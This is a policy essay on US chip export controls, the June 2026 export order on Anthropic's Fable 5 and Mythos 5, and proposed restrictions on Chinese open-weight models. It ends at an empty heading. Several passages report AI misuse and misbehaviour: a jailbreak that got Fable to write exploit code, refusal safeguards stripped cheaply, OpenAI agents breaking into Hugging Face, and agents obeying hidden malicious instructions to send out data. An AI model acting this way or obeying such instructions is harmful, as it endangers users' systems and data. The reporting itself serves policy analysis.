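BIS can require a licence based on a chip's destination, the company receiving it or how that company will use it. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule extended the requirement to five more countries and to data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that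 a foreign data centre may need authorisation for chips it already has if it later takes on a Chinese company as a customer. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but the US rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

A licence requirement may still allow exports, depending on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its merits. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing only the review policy, not the list of controlled goods.

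BIS can also send a letter telling a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes these "is informed" letters as confidential. Nvidia received one in August 2022, six weeks before the government published its first general controls on AI chips for China. Letters are fast, which helps when a buyer might otherwise stockpile. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that they don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licences do, according to S&P Global (2026). A letter also need not bind the recipient's competitors. Letters give more reason to worry about favouritism than published rules, which at least show everyone which companies they cover.

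The controls also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". An American AI company may therefore need a licence before one of its French engineers can work on a controlled product. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

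### A market for 80 chips

Unlike a tariff, which raises prices for domestic buyers, an export limit lowers them, because sellers must sell at home the goods they can no longer export.

Suppose a country has 80 chips to sell. Home buyers want 100 − P chips at a price of P, and so do foreign buyers. With free trade, total demand is 200 − 2P, which equals 80 when the price is 60. Each group buys 40 chips and the seller earns 4,800. Some home buyers would have paid nearly 100 for a chip and others little more than 60. The total difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay, called the home buyers' surplus, is ½ × 40 × 40, or 800.

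Now suppose the government bans exports. Home buyers will take all 80 chips only if the price falls to 20. The seller's revenue drops to 1,600, and the home buyers' surplus rises to ½ × 80 × 80, or 3,200. The seller loses 3,200 and the buyers gain 2,400, so the country is 800 worse off. This is because foreigners would have paid 2,400 for 40 of the chips, which are worth only 1,600 to the home buyers who now get them.

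These results depend heavily on the assumption that chip supply is fixed. If competing manufacturers could make any number of chips at a cost of 60 each, the price would be 60 with or without a ban, and domestic buyers would gain nothing from it. Chip factories take years to build, so the assumption is reasonable over one year but poor over ten.

The example also assumes that the seller accepts whatever price is needed to sell every chip. Under the ban, a seller without competitors would earn more by holding back 30 chips and selling 50 at a price of 50, which brings in 2,500. The buyers' surplus would then rise only to 1,250, and the country would lose 1,850.

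The example assumes that foreign buyers have no other supplier. Suppose instead that a foreign manufacturer can make an equally good chip for 70. With free trade it sells nothing, because the imported chip costs 60. After the ban it can sell 30 chips at home for 70 each. The export ban protects it as a tariff imposed by its own government would, and its sales may pay for research that makes its next chip cheaper.

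The example leaves out security. A loss of 800 might be worth accepting if the 40 chips would have been used for something dangerous. It also leaves out the market for AI models, where home developers may earn more because their foreign rivals are short of chips.

### What chipmakers and chip buyers want

The companies' positions are much as the example predicts. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, opposed the controls for years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as calling the concession of the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". He also argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, which is the point about the manufacturer with a cost of 70.

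In April 2025 Anthropic asked the American government for tighter controls and more action against smuggling, mentioning chips hidden in false baby bumps and packed with live lobsters. Nvidia called these tall tales and said America couldn't win in AI by manipulating regulators. Each company favoured the policy that suited its position in the market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a lead gives American developers time to be careful, and he would presumably think so even if Anthropic bought no Nvidia chips. But Anthropic also relies on chips designed by Google and Amazon, so cheaper Nvidia chips would help it less than they would help some of its rivals.

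The GAIN AI Act, a US bill of 2025, is a better test of the buyers' interest. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic supported it. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Giving American customers priority has much more to do with who has to wait for chips than with whether a Chinese laboratory can be trusted with them.

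Nvidia doesn't raise its prices until demand equals supply, so many customers queue, and waiting currently matters more than price. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that overall revenue would not suffer because so many other customers were waiting.

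The example fits this case if the seller charges only 20 under free trade. Buyers at home and abroad then want 160 chips, and half of those orders go unfilled. A ban leaves the seller's revenue at 1,600 and gives home buyers every chip. They still pay 20 per chip, but more of them get what they ordered. In such a market, a chipmaker loses little at first from an export ban. Nvidia worries about the years after the backlog clears, when it may want back the customers in Singapore and Malaysia that it had to turn away.

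### The H200

The United States announced its first broad controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". A further round that began in December 2024 included new limits on foreign-made products (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). In January 2025 the Biden administration added a worldwide rule that sorted countries into tiers, but the next administration never enforced it.

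In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip, for a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra recounts. It is hard to see how a payment to the Treasury would reduce any danger the sale posed to national security.

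The details are in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. Some of its conditions concern security. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. (The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States.)

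Other conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any order from a customer in the United States, and won't take up factory capacity that could make similar or better chips for Americans. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. The GAIN AI Act would have imposed similar requirements.

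A cap like this has a different effect from a ban. In the market for 80 chips, limiting exports to half of home sales would keep about 53 chips at home and send 27 abroad. The home price would fall to about 47 and the foreign price would rise to about 73. Compared with free trade, the seller would lose about 356 and home buyers would gain about 622, so the country would gain about 267 overall, at the expense of foreign buyers. A 25 per cent export tax instead of the cap would give the country a net gain of about 233. The government collected its 25 per cent as an import tariff by routing the chips through the United States, perhaps because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

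An outright export ban makes the country imposing it poorer, so its supporters need a reason other than national income. An export cap or tax can make the country richer. The January rule is therefore easier to explain as economic policy than the stricter ban it replaced. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives a security reason for the rule's supply conditions, that China's computing capabilities should not exceed those of the United States. This justification is instrumental, since it concerns which country is ahead. In the bureau's announcement, Kessler defended the rule partly on industrial grounds, saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

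The American gain depended on China wanting the chips, and Beijing held most of them back. HeadTopics' *About 600,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips stored in Hong Kong*, a Reuters report from November, gives the chronology. By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July Chinese officials told companies that they could buy a limited number of chips for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese processors for running the models. By the autumn several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, while about 600,000 more were stored in Hong Kong.

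Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) thought the first deliveries in August came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips already dominated the market.

Beijing's limit on chip imports is protectionism in the ordinary sense. It keeps out a better foreign product so that domestic producers can sell theirs, and Chinese AI developers pay higher prices as a result. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier. Beijing also has a security reason for the limit. Washington has banned, taxed and re-permitted the same kind of chip within a year, so depending on American chips would be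 rash.

On 17 November Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 and related licensed chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that these chips had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter and that Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. The day before, BIS had released its rule on data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures against the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

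### Did the controls slow China down?

Alvin Wang Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the controls backfired. They say the gap with China narrowed over three years of restrictions because China had to build cheaper and more self-sufficient AI, which it then gave away. They cite figures from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can use many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

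This is good evidence that Chinese models are popular with developers who compare prices. It leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly and measures use rather than ability. China's leading AI firms still have far less revenue than OpenAI and Anthropic.

Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute makes a similar case in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026). He points to a Chinese model released in June that may match Anthropic's Mythos in cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. If both claims are right, American chips are no longer necessary for that level of ability. But one such model would not show how many more China could have trained with better hardware.

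A narrowing gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them. Someone who thinks the controls worked can point to how hard Chinese companies try to get round them, which they would not do if they had good domestic alternatives. UA.News reports that China's leading laboratories have used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in data centres outside the country. Inside China, a server with about eight of these banned chips costs more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules still allow, at a list price of over $35 billion.

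The Blackwell price is a better measure than the H200 price of what the American controls cost Chinese developers. Washington had licensed the H200s, but Beijing kept them in Hong Kong, so China caused at least part of the H200 shortage in late 2026.

Graylin and Rosenwasser read Beijing's refusal differently. They argue that a country racing to build the best possible model above all else would not turn down the better chip. A country that expected a long race and thought the supply could stop at any time might turn it down, accepting slower models for a few years in return for a chip industry that no foreign government could shut down. China was already spending heavily on that industry before 2022, so the controls can't have started the effort, though they gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy Chinese chips.

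The two sides are largely talking about different industries. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI developers, who pay more for less computing power and make up part of the difference by learning from American models. They have probably also helped Chinese chipmakers, whose strongest competitor has mostly left the market. The second effect grows with time and undermines the first, but nobody has measured either well enough to say whether or when the second will outweigh the first.

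### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world.

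Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to a particular AI model.

Lutnick gave no basis for the restriction, according to Bloomberg's account of his letter in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer.

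The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. The government has published no assessment of its own. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

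The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing.

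The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered every foreigner. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS doesn't already have that power.

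The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so giving it access amounts to handing over the model. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that people can also sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version, with much effort, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

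### Whether the order was protectionist

Foreign leaders saw the order as a warning about dependence on the United States. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it showed what can happen with "overreliance on certain models". French President Emmanuel Macron called the reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to an Al Jazeera report carried by the Grenada Chronicle. He also used that week's G7 meeting to seek a way around the order. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks about giving "trusted partners" abroad access to the models. Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for European AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced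 Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

It is fair to call the order nationalist, since it sorts users by nationality, but "protectionist" is harder to defend because it is difficult to find anybody the order protected. It took a leading American product off the world market and showed foreign customers that they could lose others overnight. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models. The Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser count this, and releases from Rio de Janeiro and Japan, as responses to the order. Because models take much longer than a day to train, the order can have influenced only the timing and advertising of these releases.

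The chip example doesn't support the protectionist reading. Banning chip exports leaves more chips for home buyers because the supply is limited, but Anthropic can serve American and Canadian customers with the same model. Shutting out the Canadians helps the Americans only if Anthropic is short of computing power to run it. In this case the Americans lost access too. Home users had something close to an advantage for only four days, from 26 to 30 June, when a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure had Mythos back and foreign ones did not.

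A rival American developer might have gained, since customers who lost Fable could turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained on sale. But Gold reports for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Amazon also develops models, but it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it would have been hurting its own business. The government's quarrel with Anthropic over military contracts is a more plausible improper motive. If that was the reason, the order was a punishment, and the objection to it is that officials could single out a company they disliked.

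The order was poorly designed. A jailbreak works the same way whoever types it, so a rule against foreigners would have left an American criminal with full access, if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written. If weaker models could do the same things, restricting Fable alone removed very little danger. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, rightly asked Lutnick whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

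The rule may have distinguished people by nationality simply because export law was the tool available. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order on AI that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials who were alarmed on a Friday afternoon had no general power to stop a release, but they could use a law that applies only to foreigners. A testing law of the kind Amodei proposed that month would have let them restrict the model for everyone, with stated reasons and a set procedure, and Macron would have had less reason to object.

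How the United States treats its allies is the more lasting question. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on chip controls, complained on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that Canadians couldn't use the models while loopholes let China get the chips used to make them. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported after the reversal that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models and criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. A government that uses access to reward helpful partners has a reason to keep them dependent, but the June order gave allies a reason to look elsewhere.

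### China's limits on its own models

China may do something similar. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes talks between the authorities and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about new export limits for the most advanced models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The stated aims are national security and control over advanced technology, and concern about American models such as Mythos added urgency. These were still discussions in July, so the scope of any rule was undecided.

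Such a limit would take away Chinese developers' main advantage abroad, which is that anyone can download their models and run them cheaply. It would do little for Chinese users, since stopping a company in Brazil from downloading a model doesn't make the model any better for them. The exception is when a Chinese company runs a model for foreign customers on its own servers. This uses chips that are scarce in China, and limiting the service would free some of them.

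American developers would gain more. Reuters expected costs to rise for many businesses that use Chinese models, and some of those businesses would presumably go back to paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Jamison calls the plan a misstep for this reason and wants the United States to respond by selling its own models as widely as possible. The gain would come gradually, because companies abroad could keep using models they had already downloaded until those became too outdated.

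## Restrictions on foreign AI models in home markets

Beijing has discussed keeping China's best models from foreigners but has not done so. The US government could also shut Chinese models out of the US market, which would be the most familiar kind of protectionism. A ban, a procurement rule or an official warning takes a cheaper foreign product away from home users, who then pay more for an alternative.

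### What users lose

Suppose a foreign model does a unit of work for $1, and home users want 100 − 10P units at a price of P dollars. They buy 90 units. Home developers sell nothing, because each unit costs them $2 to provide. If the government bans the foreign model, the home developers charge $5 and users buy 50 units. The users are $280 worse off. They pay $4 more for each of the 50 units they still buy, $200 in total, and they lose another $80 because they give up 40 units that were worth having at the old price. The home developers make a profit of $150, so the country as a whole loses $130.

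Real price gaps can be larger than this. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one). R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts Zhipu's GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, US government evaluators thought GLM 5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older. A user who lost access to GLM 5.2 would therefore pay more but might get a better model.

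Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, switched from Anthropic's Claude to a DeepSeek model in June 2026, after its monthly AI bill had exceeded its payroll. The switch cut the cost of running the model by about 95 per cent, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and nearly halved its spending on AI.

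Unlike a ban on foreign cars, a ban on foreign open-weight models takes few direct sales from the developer, because anyone can download the models free and users pay whoever owns the computers they run on. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. Banning Qwen would cost Alibaba little revenue at first, while American companies that host Chinese models would lose business to American companies that sell their own.

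### How much American companies use Chinese models

Published figures run from about 4 per cent to 89 per cent because they measure different things.

The best-known figures come from OpenRouter. In July 2026, about 58 per cent of the tokens that US companies processed through it went to Chinese models, three times the share in mid-January, according to *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a Chinese financial news report from 华尔街见闻. In early 2025 the share was below 10 per cent. Uren gives a similar figure for August, when 60 per cent of American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures exclude direct sales by OpenAI and Anthropic, which inflates the Chinese share, but they also exclude companies that run Chinese models on their own machines, which reduces it.

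A September survey for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures measured spending on models instead. It covered 400 US business decision-makers, who together control more than $4 billion of AI spending. Chinese models received 89 per cent of their spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61 per cent, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another Chinese report on the survey. But open models accounted for only 4 per cent of US companies' spending on models, so the Chinese share of the total was about 3.6 per cent.

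Price explains most of the difference between the OpenRouter and Menlo figures. Menlo found that open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average and closed ones $0.70. It estimated that open models processed about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. At the closed price, those tokens would have cost users about $1.65 billion more each month. A ban on Chinese models would cost users less than that, because they would use fewer tokens, switch to American open models for some tasks and choose cheaper closed models for others.

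Downloads are the weakest measure of use, because a company may download a model once and run it for a year, or download the same files every night and hardly use them. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

### The argument of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures placed it within one generation of the American frontier. The US government was already considering what to do about such models. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, Axios reported that officials had looked at sanctions, security warnings, and an executive order that would make US companies liable for Chinese models they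 host. The Commerce Department had drafted rules as early as the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former adviser to the Trump administration, then wrote on X that the government wouldn't need to ban Chinese models. He wrote that agencies could raise doubts about them, creating "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," including banks and hospitals. He added that the government probably shouldn't scare the largest cloud companies out of hosting the models, because start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts.

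According to The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026), Ball presented this as a guess about what the administration would eventually do, and he posted a follow-up to clarify his position. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, nonetheless says he advocated government guidance. The confusion is understandable, since someone who only expects a policy doesn't usually explain how to avoid overdoing it. But OpenAI would gain from such warnings whether Ball, its strategist, recommended or only expected them.

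Ball argued more broadly that open weights are "ungovernable" and deter investment in AI, because a company that spends billions on a model may not earn the money back if a rival gives away something similar. He expected this to end with the state running AI development, which he called "full AI communism". Similar reasoning justifies patents, which also raise prices for users so that inventors can recover their costs. But a patent protects a particular invention for a limited time, while warnings about Chinese models would protect American developers from competition in general.

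Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says the approach Ball described is protectionism without the usual burden of proof. A US company that wants duties on dumped imports, meaning goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices, has to show that the prices are too low and that they injure an American industry, and importers can contest the evidence. A regulator who tells a bank to think carefully about Chinese AI doesn't have to show anything, and the bank probably won't sue its regulator just to use a cheaper chatbot.

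David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking protection through testing rules, also objected to protection through restrictions on foreign models. He called the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" unacceptable and said several federal agencies had already blocked Chinese AI without much justification. He also thought restricting access to models with strong hacking abilities was futile once a model like Kimi K3 existed. The commentator Philippe Lemoine saw the dispute as a public version of one inside the administration, where industry lobbyists, opponents of China and people worried about advanced AI all wanted restrictions for different reasons. This resembles Yandle's coalition of bootleggers and Baptists.

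Some participants said the Chinese models were a form of dumping, in which China subsidises its developers until American competitors fail and then raises prices. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, asked whether free software such as Linux would count as dumping too. Truth on the Market doubts that a laboratory giving its models away could later raise prices enough to recover its losses. Users could keep running the versions they already had, so the laboratory could charge more only for new ones. This may be starting, as the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The developers would still need a large technical lead over every other free model before many users agreed to pay much.

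### Who signed the letters

Two groups of companies defended open models in public letters that week. The first letter, dated 22 July, came from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. They wrote that denying American start-ups models available abroad would entrench incumbents and "function as a tax on intelligence", as quoted by the Atlantic Council. Nearly half the founders in a survey they cited used open-weight models in their products. Y Combinator owns shares in many start-ups that buy AI, so it profits when AI is cheap and in this case has the same interest as other users.

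Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and many others signed the second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, but Anthropic didn't. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. They also conceded that developers lose control of a model after releasing its weights.

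The signatories stand to gain in different ways. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and many of the other signatories want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic's hold on the market, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. DoorDash and Coinbase save money by using Chinese models. Meta, the French developer Mistral and the US start-up Reflection release open models themselves.

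That last group's interests are less clear than its signatures suggest. The signatories all defend open weights, but the letter doesn't commit them to defending foreign open-weight models. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours restrictions, complains that the letter never mentions China. Reflection could therefore sign it sincerely and still benefit from a ban on Kimi, which would remove the strongest competitor to its own free model.

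OpenAI's signature on the letter is the hardest to interpret because, according to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* remarks that OpenAI would lose very little by endorsing the letter in public while seeking the opposite in private. Foundation Capital, a venture investor, has its own reasons to want cheap models. If the lobbying report is right, OpenAI's private position is better evidence of its interests than its public one, because Chinese competition puts pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic to cut prices.

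### The security case for restrictions

Critics of Chinese models make several different accusations, and only some of them are reasons to stop an American company from using one.

The best evidence of danger concerns hacking. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Bot Mutiny reports that Zhipu's model normally refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests, but that testers reduced this to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. The committees also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

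Banning American businesses from using Chinese models, as Airbnb does with Qwen, would do almost nothing to reduce the hacking risk. Attackers can download Zhipu's model anywhere, and a bank that has never used Chinese AI is just as exposed to it. A ban could also weaken defences. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because commercial services had blocked the work, according to the Atlantic Council. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that the attacking models were American. The hacking evidence supports limits on releasing models capable of such attacks, whoever makes them.

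The risk to the company using the model is a better reason for restricting its use. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, reports that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. An agent that reads email could obey a command hidden in a message and send a customer list to a stranger. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers have also found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive topic. These findings are good reasons to keep such models out of power stations until someone has tested them for that use. They don't show that every Chinese model is unsafe for every use, and the CNAS figure covers only DeepSeek.

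The House committees add that ordinary tests may miss hidden problems. Uren replies that this is true of any AI system, wherever its developer is based. DoorDash treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the files. A government could require the same precautions of any company using any model in a sensitive system.

Concerns about data depend on who runs the model. If an American official types a secret into DeepSeek's own app, it goes to a server in China, where the law gives the government wide access to companies' data. If a US company runs the same model on its own computers, the text can stay there. The technology scholar Samm Sacks makes this point in Semafor, and the House committees accept that hosting in the United States substantially reduces the risk. American services collect users' prompts too, so for users the Chinese risk differs only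 in which government can demand them.

### Distillation

The accusation that Chinese developers copied American models concerns harm to American developers, not to users. In an advisory of 8 September, three US security agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies recognise distillation as a legitimate research technique (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*), but they object to extracting restricted capabilities on an industrial scale. The House committees say the developers did this through fake accounts and proxy networks.

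The evidence that distillation happened is stronger than the evidence that it explains how good the Chinese models are. In July US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026). Fable 5 was on sale for only about three days in June before the export order, and for about two weeks in July before Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training but could hardly have built the whole model on them. Ball himself and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert both doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, according to Lawfare.

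Moonshot didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment. China's commerce ministry rejected the wider accusations in September. Chinese laboratories also acquire some of the knowledge legally. The House committees cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling them training data.

Even if every accusation is true, distillation is a weak safety reason for a ban. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but a regulator can test for that directly, and a model that passes is no more dangerous to its user because it was distilled. Bessent compared the models to counterfeit goods, according to OODA Loop, but that is an argument about property, since governments often seize counterfeits to protect the trademark owner. Just Security, a legal commentary site, argues that a wronged company should go to the International Trade Commission,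 which investigates unfair imports, and that using national security powers for this would be an abuse. At the commission, the company would have to present evidence and the Chinese developer could respond.

American developers can also protect themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic said outsiders could extract 90 to 99 per cent less of its models' reasoning because of new technical defences. The defences cost Anthropic some revenue and may inconvenience honest customers, but they don't raise prices for companies that use Qwen.

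### Dependence

The House committees worry most that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models as rural telephone companies came to depend on Huawei. Huawei's equipment was cheap and worked well, but Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment. The committees say Beijing wants the same dependence in AI, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe China's approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that state support contributed substantially to the success of China's open models but was not the only cause, and that this support might not last.

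The companies in the committees' investigation seem less dependent on Chinese models than this suggests. DoorDash had 25 families of Chinese models in serious use. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If Beijing stopped releasing models, companies would also keep the copies they already had, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in June.

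The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) also suggests a remedy that wouldn't take anything away from users. It describes companies as choosing between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, and calls for a national programme to develop American open-weight models. Subsidising these models would also favour home producers, but taxpayers would bear the cost and users would gain another cheap model. In the example at the start of this section, a subsidy that brought the home developers' price down to $1 would leave users as well off as they were before the ban.

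### What Washington has restricted

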